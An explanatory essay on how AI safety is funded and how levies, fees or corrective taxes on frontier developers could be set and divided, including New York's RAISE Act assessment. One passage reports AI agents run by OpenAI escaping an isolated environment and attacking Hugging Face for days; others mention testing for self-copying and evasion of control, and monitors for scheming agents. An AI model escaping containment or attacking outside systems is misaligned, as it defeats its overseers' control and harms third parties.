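# Making AI developers pay for safety: levies, required contributions and the problem of tracing shared risks

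## Who pays for AI safety now

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure or actions that nobody intended. So far governments, charities and a few AI companies have paid for most of this work voluntarily. The law could instead require AI developers to pay, above all frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes how the taxation of AI moved within a few years from an academic debate about "robot taxes" to bills and proposals from US senators. Most of those proposals would spend the money on workers, infrastructure or a public wealth fund rather than specifically on safety.

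The money pays for research, testing, regulation and defenses. Researchers look for ways to make models behave as their makers intend, which is known as alignment. Testers measure what a model can do, including whether it can help with a cyberattack, copy itself or evade human control, and whether its safeguards hold against someone determined to get round them. Regulators need staff who can read a developer's safety reports and tell when something is missing. Society also needs defenses for when these measures fail, such as teams that patch vulnerable software or watch for new pathogens. A developer can do much of the research and testing itself, but most of the defenses are in other organizations, such as hospitals, power companies and government departments.

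### Taxpayers

Britain has the best-funded public tester of frontier models. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* records an allocation of £240 million to the institute in the government's 2025 spending plans. The institute has no power to compel anyone, and a Bloomberg columnist pointed out in Mint that its dealings with AI companies are voluntary.

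In October 2026 the British government announced much more funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an additional £120 million for the institute (over an unstated number of years), £165 million for defenses against biological threats, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a center that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, puts the total for these security items at over £415 million. About 70 percent of that goes to defenses in society, and the rest goes to the institute, which tests the models. British taxpayers are therefore paying for protection against a technology that, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*, firms in the United States and China largely control.

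The American counterpart has a much smaller budget. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That came out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement work, a figure from *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). A bill before the House would give the center $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million.

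The United States is home to most of the leading AI developers but spends a fraction of what Britain does on its government AI safety center, though published comparisons differ on the size of the gap. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts British funding at almost six times the American. The two probably start from different budget figures. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operational budget at $15 million, which would give a ratio of about six. By November 2026, when CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it also had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported.

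### Donors

Philanthropy pays for much of the testing done outside governments and companies. The best-known recipient is METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Its first large-scale funding came in 2024, when the Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at TED, committed about $38 million to a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND. In August 2026 METR reported roughly $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

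METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which companies meter language model use. This kind of independence is hard to copy. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls funding for outside assessors brittle and warns that many small ones could come to depend on the companies they assess. Even with the money it has raised, METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to its chief executive, Beth Barnes (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*).

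### Gifts from companies

Developers spend money on safety internally, and some also fund outside work. The outside gifts are small, except for one that is very large but rather ambiguous.

The oldest shared fund is the AI Safety Fund, which dates from October 2023 and totals a little over $10 million. The money came from several philanthropists and the four founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In the second round of grants, 11 recipients shared more than $5 million for projects such as monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. They were selected from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects and has announced no further contributions.

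In Britain, companies have contributed to a public program of research grants, the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In February 2026 new partners brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of it, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which also promised a second round of grants that summer. But the institute now says on the program's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and a similar program in 2026 is unlikely. It gives no reason, and since the coalition also included governments and charities, this is not evidence that the companies withdrew. It does show how hard it is for research groups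 to plan around voluntary funding.

The exception is Anthropic, which said on October 18, 2026 that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The board could add a further 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline it has yet to disclose (The Straits Times, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*). At the $965 billion valuation in AP's *Philanthropy Anthropic* (2026), 5 percent would be worth about $48 billion, more than 500 times the British institute's annual budget. Some of the money may go to safety research, but it shouldn't be counted as safety funding because nothing announced so far requires that. The uses Anthropic has named are donations to nonprofits, direct payments to specific populations and help with AI's effects on jobs. RTTNews' *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reports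 that the fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic and that shareholders must still approve the transfer.

### How the sums compare with the industry

Excluding that stake, the funding comes to roughly $216 million. This consists of about $89 million for the British institute's yearly budget, $36 million for the Alignment Project, $71 million for METR, and $10 million each for CAISI and the AI Safety Fund. The amounts for the British institute and the Alignment Project are converted at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, where £120 million is $161 million. The total overstates a normal year because it mixes annual budgets with one-time commitments. It may also count some money twice, since the British institute funds both METR and the Alignment Project. It leaves out smaller donors and the October 2026 package, which would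 add about $557 million over an unknown number of years.

Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to The AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package*. The AZB is a minor outlet, but its figure is good enough for a sense of scale. The $216 million is under 2 percent of that. Investment in computing is larger still. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, includes compute deals worth $500 billion in a list of the company's recent moves. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the deals as ordinary business.

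These ratios do not prove that anyone spends too little. They leave out what developers spend on their own safety teams, which may well be the largest item. Hatheway (2026) observes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the people able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. A small budget could also, in principle, be the right one, so the case that developers underspend has to rest on their incentives.

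### Why developers may spend too little

The first reason is that much of the harm would fall on other people. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. Suppose a round of testing costs a developer $10 million and would prevent $30 million of expected damage, $6 million of it to the developer and $24 million to everyone else. Testing would leave society as a whole $20 million better off but the developer $4 million worse off, so a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it.

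AI work has already imposed costs on outsiders. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an isolated environment escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, for several days, Business Standard reports. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's work. A case from October 22, 2026 is less clear-cut. Governments and companies around the world took websites down after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. LBC counts 32 British government services among those that went offline for a time. The disruption was a cost to outsiders, but the flaws were already there, and outsiders also benefited from having them found before criminals did. A charge that counted only the cost would discourage useful work.

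A second reason concerns knowledge. A good method for testing models is close to what economists call a public good: one developer's use of it leaves just as much for the others, and once it is public nobody can easily keep them from using it. The AI Security Institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and RAND and METR set out to build tools that all frontier developers could use. That is the most useful way to handle such work and also the reason a profit-seeking company may not pay for it. Picture four developers, A, B, C and D, and a $100 million program of shared research that would spare each of them $40 million in losses. Together they would gain $160 million, so the program is worth having. Any one of them that paid for it alone would lose $60 million, while any one that waited for a rival to pay would gain $40 million for nothing. So each waits. (The argument is weaker for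 safeguards that a company builds into its own product and keeps secret, since rivals cannot simply take those.)

Competition can make both problems worse. In a reply to Calvin, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block legitimate biologists, and that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising looser filters. He also says that Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but held back general release until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready, and probably gave up a significant part of its lead by doing so.

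The same reply contains the best-known argument on the other side, Amodei's description of Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top" in which a leading company shows that careful development is possible and the rest of the industry has to match it. Customers, courts and investors may also already punish carelessness. A business will not hand its records to an agent that leaks them. Hatheway cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54 percent of respondents were wary of AI, and argues that AI will not be widely adopted unless people trust it. A company that expects to pay damages has a reason to prevent harm. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing spends roughly 80 of its 261 main pages on risk factors, so the company's lawyers evidently think investors should care about those risks.

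These pressures are real, and they work best when the person harmed is a customer who can see what went wrong and leave. They are much weaker when the victim is a stranger, who may never learn which model an attacker used and so would not know which company to sue. A very large disaster could also cost more than the company responsible is worth, and the threat of damages stops growing once they would bankrupt it. Amodei is also an interested party, and the example of the biology filters weakens the argument because the market rewarded the less careful seller. On balance, the incentives to underspend look strongest for rare, severe harms to outsiders and for research that everyone can use. For ordinary product reliability, the market probably provides most of the incentive needed.

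### Five ways to charge

A government that wants to correct this can choose from several instruments, which differ in who pays and how the amount is set. In public debate, people often call all of them "taxes".

| Instrument | Who pays | What sets the amount | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tax | Taxpayers at large | The government's overall need for revenue | The general budget |
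| Levy | A defined group, such as frontier developers | A formula in law | A stated purpose, such as safety research |
| Cost-recovery fee | The companies that a regulator oversees | What the oversight costs | The regulator |
| Risk-based premium | Each company, according to the danger it adds | An estimate of that company's risk | An insurer or a common fund |
| In-kind obligation | A defined group, in work, staff, compute or access | A duty in a law or permit | Nowhere: the company supplies the work itself |

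General taxation funds the British institute. New York's assessment on large developers is a cost-recovery fee. Rules that would make developers spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety, or admit outside evaluators to their offices, are in-kind obligations. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new biosecurity lab up to £200 million in model credits, which is a voluntary in-kind contribution.

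Each instrument suits a different part of the problem. Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to reduce harm by making companies bear the harm they cause, to spread costs and gains more evenly, and to pay for oversight. A risk-based premium serves the first purpose, because a developer can lower its bill by becoming safer. A flat-rate levy doesn't reward developers for becoming safer, but it can pay for the shared research that A, B, C and D were each waiting for someone else to fund. A cost-recovery fee would keep a testing agency running but would not fund that research.

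Suppose the four developers must jointly cover a safety budget of $100 million. A has revenue of $50 billion a year, B $30 billion, C $19 billion and D $1 billion, so the budget is 0.1 percent of their combined $100 billion. A uses 40 percent of their total training compute, and the others use 20 percent each. D also publishes its model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it where D cannot monitor it. D cannot recall the model once others have copied it.

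## How much money to raise

A government that wants A, B, C and D to cover a $100 million safety budget has to explain how it chose that figure. The right amount depends on what the charge is for. If the charge is meant to fund a safety program, it should raise what the program costs. If it is meant to make developers take account of the harm they might do to others, it should equal the expected harm. The government can also ask how much spending on AI safety would be worthwhile for society, whoever pays. With plausible inputs, these approaches give amounts ranging from a few million dollars to hundreds of billions.

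Faivre and Cen argue that the rate of an AI tax should depend on which of three purposes it serves. The rate of a corrective tax should be close to the harm that one more unit of the taxed activity does to other people. A redistributive tax can target unusually large profits and give the money to, for example, people who live near data centers and whose electricity bills have risen. A tax that funds oversight only has to cover the cost of that oversight, and they would keep its rate as low as that allows to avoid distorting the market. They do not say which purpose should come first. Redistribution is the least related to safety, because people who lose work or pay higher bills need compensation more than they need research.

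### Adding up the cost of a program

The simplest method is to list the tasks and add up their costs. An agency that tests the four developers' models might need 120 technical staff at $350,000 each including overheads ($42 million), computing time ($28 million), 20 research grants of $1 million each ($20 million), and secure offices and a system for reporting incidents ($10 million). The total is $100 million. These figures are invented, but the staffing and the total are close to those of Britain's institute.

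This doesn't require estimating the probability of a disaster, and an auditor can check every line. Agencies already ask for money this way. NIST requested $73 million for AI in its fiscal 2027 budget submission, according to Faivre and Cen.

The method has two weaknesses. It gives the cost of the tasks on the list but does not show that they are worth doing or that the list is long enough. The agency has a reason to lengthen the list, and developers have a reason to shorten it. Developers also pay no less when they become safer, unless the government divides the total according to risk.

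### Charging for expected harm

A corrective tax starts from the harm. In its simplest form the charge is

t = p × L

where p is the probability that an activity causes a loss and L is the size of the loss to everyone except the company that pays. Suppose a training run adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss. The charge is $10 million. If the true probability could be ten times higher or lower, the charge could be anything from $1 million to $100 million.

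L excludes the developer's own losses because the developer already has a reason to avoid them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) applies the same logic to jobs. When a company automates, its former workers have less to spend, and all N companies in the market lose sales. The company that automated bears 1/N of that loss, so the right tax covers only the rest.

The tax works by giving developers a financial reason to reduce risk. Suppose a $4 million round of testing and repairs would halve the risk of the training run. Without a tax, a developer that considers only its own finances skips it. With the tax, the work cuts the developer's bill from $10 million to $5 million, so it spends $4 million to save $5 million. The developer would make the same decision whether the government spent the remaining $5 million on safety research, roads or a rebate to every household. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*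 (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that households get all the revenue back. In its model, a tax equal to the harm that actually occurs still leads a developer to make the socially best decisions about testing and release, provided that the developer and the regulator agree about the risks.

The tax fails when the developer and the regulator disagree about the probability of harm. A developer that puts it at 1 in a million expects to pay only $1 million in damages, so it turns down the $4 million of work. Charging the developer in advance, based on the regulator's estimate, corrects that decision. But Guerreiro and colleagues find that this approach can still fail at an earlier stage, when the developer decides how many people should get a trial version. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well, so it values a large trial more than society does. To correct for that,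 the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and developers would misreport their beliefs to lower their tax.

Under their alternative, the regulator either allows release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, then approves or withdraws the model based on the results. This raises no money. It also depends on being able to withdraw the model, so D would have to hold its trial before publishing the weights.

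### What the revenue can do

A research levy can reduce the danger without changing any developer's incentives, because the research it funds makes later models safer.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows a rough comparison between requiring more safety research and slowing development. In Gan's model, three companies race through a period that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75 percent figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as a scenario rather than an estimate. Making every company devote 25 percent of its compute to safety research, up from 5 percent, lowers the chance to 53.6 percent while the race continues. A common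 rule that slows all three companies and extends the period to 69 months lowers it to 4.1 percent.

In this model, extra research helps a good deal, but slowing the race helps far more. Part of that gap comes from the assumption that half of the safety learning at the normal pace needs no dedicated compute, so waiting alone makes AI safer. If safety research advances only when somebody pays for it, the gap should be smaller.

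A single charge can both encourage developers to be safer and fund safety work if it falls as their risk falls and the revenue goes toward reducing the same harm. *The AI Layoff Trap* calls this "double duty". A tax on automation discourages excessive layoffs and pays for retraining, which makes the remaining layoffs less damaging. But the charge raises less money as it reduces risk. If the four developers carry out ten training runs a year between them and pay $10 million for each, the charge raises the full $100 million. If they halve the risk of every run, it raises $50 million, but the testers still have just as many models to test. It would be more reliable to cover the fixed costs with a flat charge and add a risk-based charge on top.

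*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that fines increase safety spending without using public money but reduce profits and might slow adoption, while subsidies increase both safety spending and profits but need funding. A levy could provide that funding, but taking too much from developers could make the outcome less safe. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, companies divide their resources between speed and safety, and giving them more resources can make the outcome safer when there are few competitors. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue is unlikely to strain any developer, but one of 20 percent might.

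### How much safety is worth buying

From society's point of view, spending should continue until the last dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm. If the first $100 million prevents $500 million of expected harm, the second prevents $200 million and the third prevents $90 million, the government should stop after the second, even though all three together would prevent far more harm than they cost.

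The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this rule to the risk that AI causes human extinction. The simplest version of his model is one line:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of national income to spend on reducing the risk, so the left side is the ratio of safety spending to what people keep for themselves. The probability of extinction is δ, and the effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of a person's remaining life, v, is measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so v is around 180. With a 1 percent risk and an η of 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

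Both η and δ change as spending grows, so Jones adds a curve with diminishing returns:

δ(s) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × e^(−αs))

The risk with no spending is δ₀, the share of it that money could remove is φ, and α sets how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent, money can remove half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The danger arrives after ten years, and Jones counts only the lives of people alive today. The optimal spending in the model is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

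| Input | Baseline value | Lower value, and resulting share of GDP | Higher value, and resulting share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0.5%: 8.3% | 2%: 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
| Part of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million: 8.3% | $15 million: 20.2% |
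| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5: 16.9% | 20: 10.2% |

Adding a future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline figure to 29.5 percent, the highest in the set. Whether to include that generation is a choice about values. Among the factual inputs, the removable risk affects the results most. The probability and the removable share affect the recommendation only through their product, so doubling either has the same effect. Cutting the removable share from 50 to 20 percent reduces recommended spending to 5.9 percent of GDP, and cutting it to 10 percent reduces spending to zero.

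Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount was at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). That is about 1,400 times today's $216 million of outside funding.

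The figures look too high even on the paper's own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per American. That lowers each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to count ten years of results from the spending but only one year of its cost. With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys about 40 cents' worth of risk reduction, so the right amount to spend is zero. With a 5 percent risk, it buys about $2 worth, and heavy spending is worthwhile again. The case for spending hundreds of billions therefore depends on the risk being well above 1 percent, or on spending reducing it more effectively than Jones assumes.

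A second model gives some support to large sums. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to be completely safe, even at the lowest risk estimates common among AI experts. But this is the most society should pay for a perfect remedy, which is different from a sensible budget for research that may fail.

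It is also unclear what the spending in Jones's analysis would buy. His main comparison is with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Nearly all of that 4 percent was lost economic activity, so the equivalent for AI would be slower development rather than laboratories and grants. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari, 2025) raises this problem and points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops. For comparison, Lashkari puts all AI investment at about 1 percent of US GDP.

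Whatever the right total is, developers could not cover it. The combined revenue of A, B, C and D is less than a third of $310 billion, so spending on that scale would have to come mostly from general taxation, or from the public through slower growth.

### Are the probabilities too uncertain to price?

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so estimates of its probability come from judgment. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Lashkari lists reasons to doubt the results, including the wording of the questions and the respondents' overconfidence. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who complained that many of the questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction. A column in The National adds that the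 full social cost of an AI system may be impossible to know until after its release. Pricing is often most needed for the harms that are hardest to price because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

One reply is that charging nothing also relies on an estimate, namely that the expected harm is zero. If the regulator is confident only that the probability is at least 1 in a million, it can charge $1 million for the training run and be fairly sure of not overcharging. Averaging several possible probabilities is riskier, because the highest and least certain one can account for almost all of the result. If 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely, the expected harm is $37 million, nearly four times what the middle probability alone would give, and almost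 all of it comes from the 1 in 10,000 figure.

A better reply is to ask how much a program must reduce the risk to break even. A $100 million program aimed at a $1 trillion loss pays for itself if it lowers the probability of that loss by 1 in 10,000. Officials can debate whether a testing agency would do that without first agreeing on the total risk, although judging how well the program works is still hard. The objection is therefore serious for a finely tuned corrective tax on catastrophic risk, but much weaker against a levy that covers the cost of a modest program.

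### Does extinction have a price?

Some people object that no sum could make up for human extinction, so putting a number on it is meaningless or offensive. But the charge puts a price on a small change in risk, and people pay for those all the time. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* uses airbags as an example. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on them and they save about 5,000 lives, which is $1.2 million per life. The usual $10 million value of a life comes from the same kind of choice: if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. (Platypus Economics also reports that Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. He wrote the paper before that.)

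An infinite price would be no use to a government, because it would justify spending everything on any reduction in the risk, however tiny, and would give no way to choose between AI, pandemics and nuclear war. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make the related argument that democratic governments cannot set policy using a prominent argument based on the interests of future generations, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do now.

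A finite price based on present lives may still be too low. Lashkari asks whether extinction is the same as the death of every individual, and anyone who values future generations will say it is worse. Even counting only present lives, about 340 million Americans at $10 million each come to $3.4 quadrillion, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing them all would justify a charge of $34 billion for one training run. That is more than the yearly revenue of B, C or D. For them the tax would amount to a ban, and the government might as well decide openly whether to permit the run. Billing a company after the catastrophe would be no better, because no company could pay.

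### Can safety research use the money?

Extra money may buy little if there are too few good researchers and projects. METR's trouble with hiring suggests that researchers are scarce. But the AI Safety Fund turned down most of the proposals in its latest round, so some projects go unfunded, though nobody has shown that the rejected ones were good.

Gan's models illustrate how returns might diminish. In his formula, raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent makes safety learning only about 1.6 times as fast. The extra compute can still be worthwhile. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), models taking it from customers. They lose 11.5 percent of the AI services they would otherwise get during the 18-month period, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. Gan assumes the shape of the returns curve, however, and measuring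 how much safety an extra dollar buys would be far more valuable than building another model.

The objection is strongest against very large and sudden increases, such as Jones's hundreds of billions or a rule that a third of AI research budgets must go to safety. It is weaker against $100 million, which is close to what a single British institute already spends. It doesn't apply to a purely corrective tax, because the government can give that revenue back to households.

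It is harder to settle when to spend the money. In Gan's model, it is best to spend early because knowledge gained early makes every later system safer. But it takes years to train researchers and build good teams, so a levy could start at what existing teams can use well and grow as they do. In the meantime, the levy could also fund computing time and repairs to vulnerable software, which don't have to wait for new alignment researchers to be trained.

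## Whom to charge and on what measure

From January 1, 2027, New York will bill large AI developers for the cost of overseeing them. The charge is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which also requires these companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The total depends on what the state spends. Dividing it is harder, because the law doesn't name a measure. Among the four developers in the example, D's share of a $100 million bill can range from $1 million to $25 million, depending on the measure.

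### New York's unfinished formula

The bill text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets two conditions that a company must meet before it owes anything. It must have trained, or started to train, a general AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual computer calculations), including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law applies to any such model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, wherever the company has its head office. Academic research at the state's accredited colleges is exempt.

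The compute test identifies models that might be dangerous, and the revenue test exempts companies that would struggle to pay. A start-up that trains a huge model before selling anything owes nothing, unless a large company controls it. A, B, C and D all have enough revenue to owe a share.

The charge is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law. As printed in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), it recovers the direct and indirect costs of administering the act, which include officials who read safety plans but not alignment research. A new center at Binghamton University will test models with separate funding of $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The assessment is therefore likely to be small. A Ukrainian news report, Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, puts the state's budget for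 carrying out the act at $10.4 million, for computer systems and staff. That figure is secondhand, and the state may eventually bill a different amount.

The penalties are uneven. A company that fails to file its disclosure statement, or leaves false information in it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.001 percent of A's revenue. A company that doesn't pay its share faces a penalty of "an amount equal to the assessments owed". Since this is on top of any other liability, it probably doubles what the company owes, though a company might argue that it only lets the state collect the debt. The section's first sentence contains a much stronger sanction. It bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed its statement and paid.

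The law requires developers to pay in "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. It could be revenue, compute, users or simply the number of companies. The state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) may write rules to settle this, but it does not appear to have published any. It announced its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That month, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* listed a duty to pay assessments but gave no amount. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late November, also mentions the payments but gives no formula.

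The best clue may be how the Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, charges cryptocurrency companies for supervision. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*, it uses two measures: the average value of the currency a company holds for customers, and the company's number of New York transactions in the previous year. The department classes each company as small, medium or large on each measure and adds the two resulting charges. An AI version might combine revenue with use in New York. Size bands are easy to administer, though a company just over a boundary pays noticeably more than one just under it.

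### Three ways to divide $100 million

The table shows each developer's bill under three measures, with the bill as a percentage of its revenue in parentheses.

| Developer | Equal shares | By revenue | By training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $25 million (0.05%) | $50 million (0.1%) | $40 million (0.08%) |
| B | $25 million (0.08%) | $30 million (0.1%) | $20 million (0.07%) |
| C | $25 million (0.13%) | $19 million (0.1%) | $20 million (0.11%) |
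| D | $25 million (2.5%) | $1 million (0.1%) | $20 million (2%) |

Equal shares make sense for costs that are about the same for every company, such as reading each company's safety plan. But they are hard on D, and they reward mergers. If B and C merged, the three remaining companies would pay $33.3 million each, so the merged company would save $16.7 million and A and D would make up the difference. Apart from merging, a developer can change its bill only by dropping below the threshold, where it would pay nothing.

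Dividing by revenue is easiest on D, which pays $1 million although it trains as much as B does and cannot recall its model. Dividing by compute charges D for its training and rewards any developer that trains less, but its rivals make up the difference. If A halved its training compute, all four developers would use the same amount and pay $25 million each. A would save $15 million, and B, C and D would each pay $5 million more. A fixed price per operation would keep the others' payments from rising, but the government would collect $80 million instead of $100 million.

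All three divisions charge only developers. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on others, including data center operators, chip importers, data brokers, businesses that use AI and employers that replace workers. It makes sense to charge developers for safety because they decide how to train a model, how long to test it and when to release it. A tax on a data center's electricity would fall equally on a careful developer and a careless one that used the same amount of power.

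### Revenue and profit

Revenue is the easiest base to check, since companies already keep audited accounts. It is loosely connected to danger, because a model with more paying customers has more people who could misuse it. The main difficulty is deciding which revenue to count. A company that builds AI into a search engine or office software can argue that very little of its income comes from AI.

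New York avoids that argument in its $500 million test by counting the revenue of the whole corporate group. But if it also divided the bill by group revenue, a developer's share could depend on products unrelated to AI. Suppose C belongs to a group that earns another $181 billion from phones and advertising. The group would have 71 percent of the four developers' combined revenue, so C's bill would rise from $19 million to $71 million without any change in its AI business.

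In the summer of 2026, House Democrats Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced a bill to tax major AI companies. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the companies would owe 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliates, whichever is more. If all the revenue of A, B, C and D came from AI services, the 3 percent rate would raise $3 billion a year, 30 times the safety budget. But the proceeds are meant for jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, not for safety. The rates would rise with unemployment, so a dangerous model would not raise them unless it put people out of work.

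A charge on profit would spare companies that are losing money, but Ramzanali points out that these include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. Even very profitable technology companies can owe little. Ramzanali cites effective federal rates of 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 3.6 percent for Meta, against an official rate of 21 percent. Multinational companies can also move their patents and software to affiliates in low-tax countries and record the profits there. And a developer could reduce a safety charge based on profit by spending more on training, which may be the activity that creates the danger. Ramzanali's list includes a tax on windfall profits and a higher corporate income tax, but both are better suited to raising general revenue.

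### Training compute and data

Compute is more closely connected to danger because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI both used compute to decide which models needed extra scrutiny. A regulator can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, and cloud companies already keep records of what their customers use.

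The connection between compute and danger weakens as training methods improve. A developer that learns to train an equally capable model with half the compute would pay half as much for a model that is just as dangerous. Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to total compute. The first company to reach a new level of capability probably adds more danger than the fourth, which arrives when similar models are already in use. A regulator could charge only for training runs close to the size of the largest so far, though it would have to keep updating the threshold.

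Developers could also try to divide a large training run into smaller ones. New York's compute test makes that harder by counting later modifications. A charge on training alone would still miss the computing power a finished model uses to produce answers, and a developer can often get better answers by letting a model work longer.

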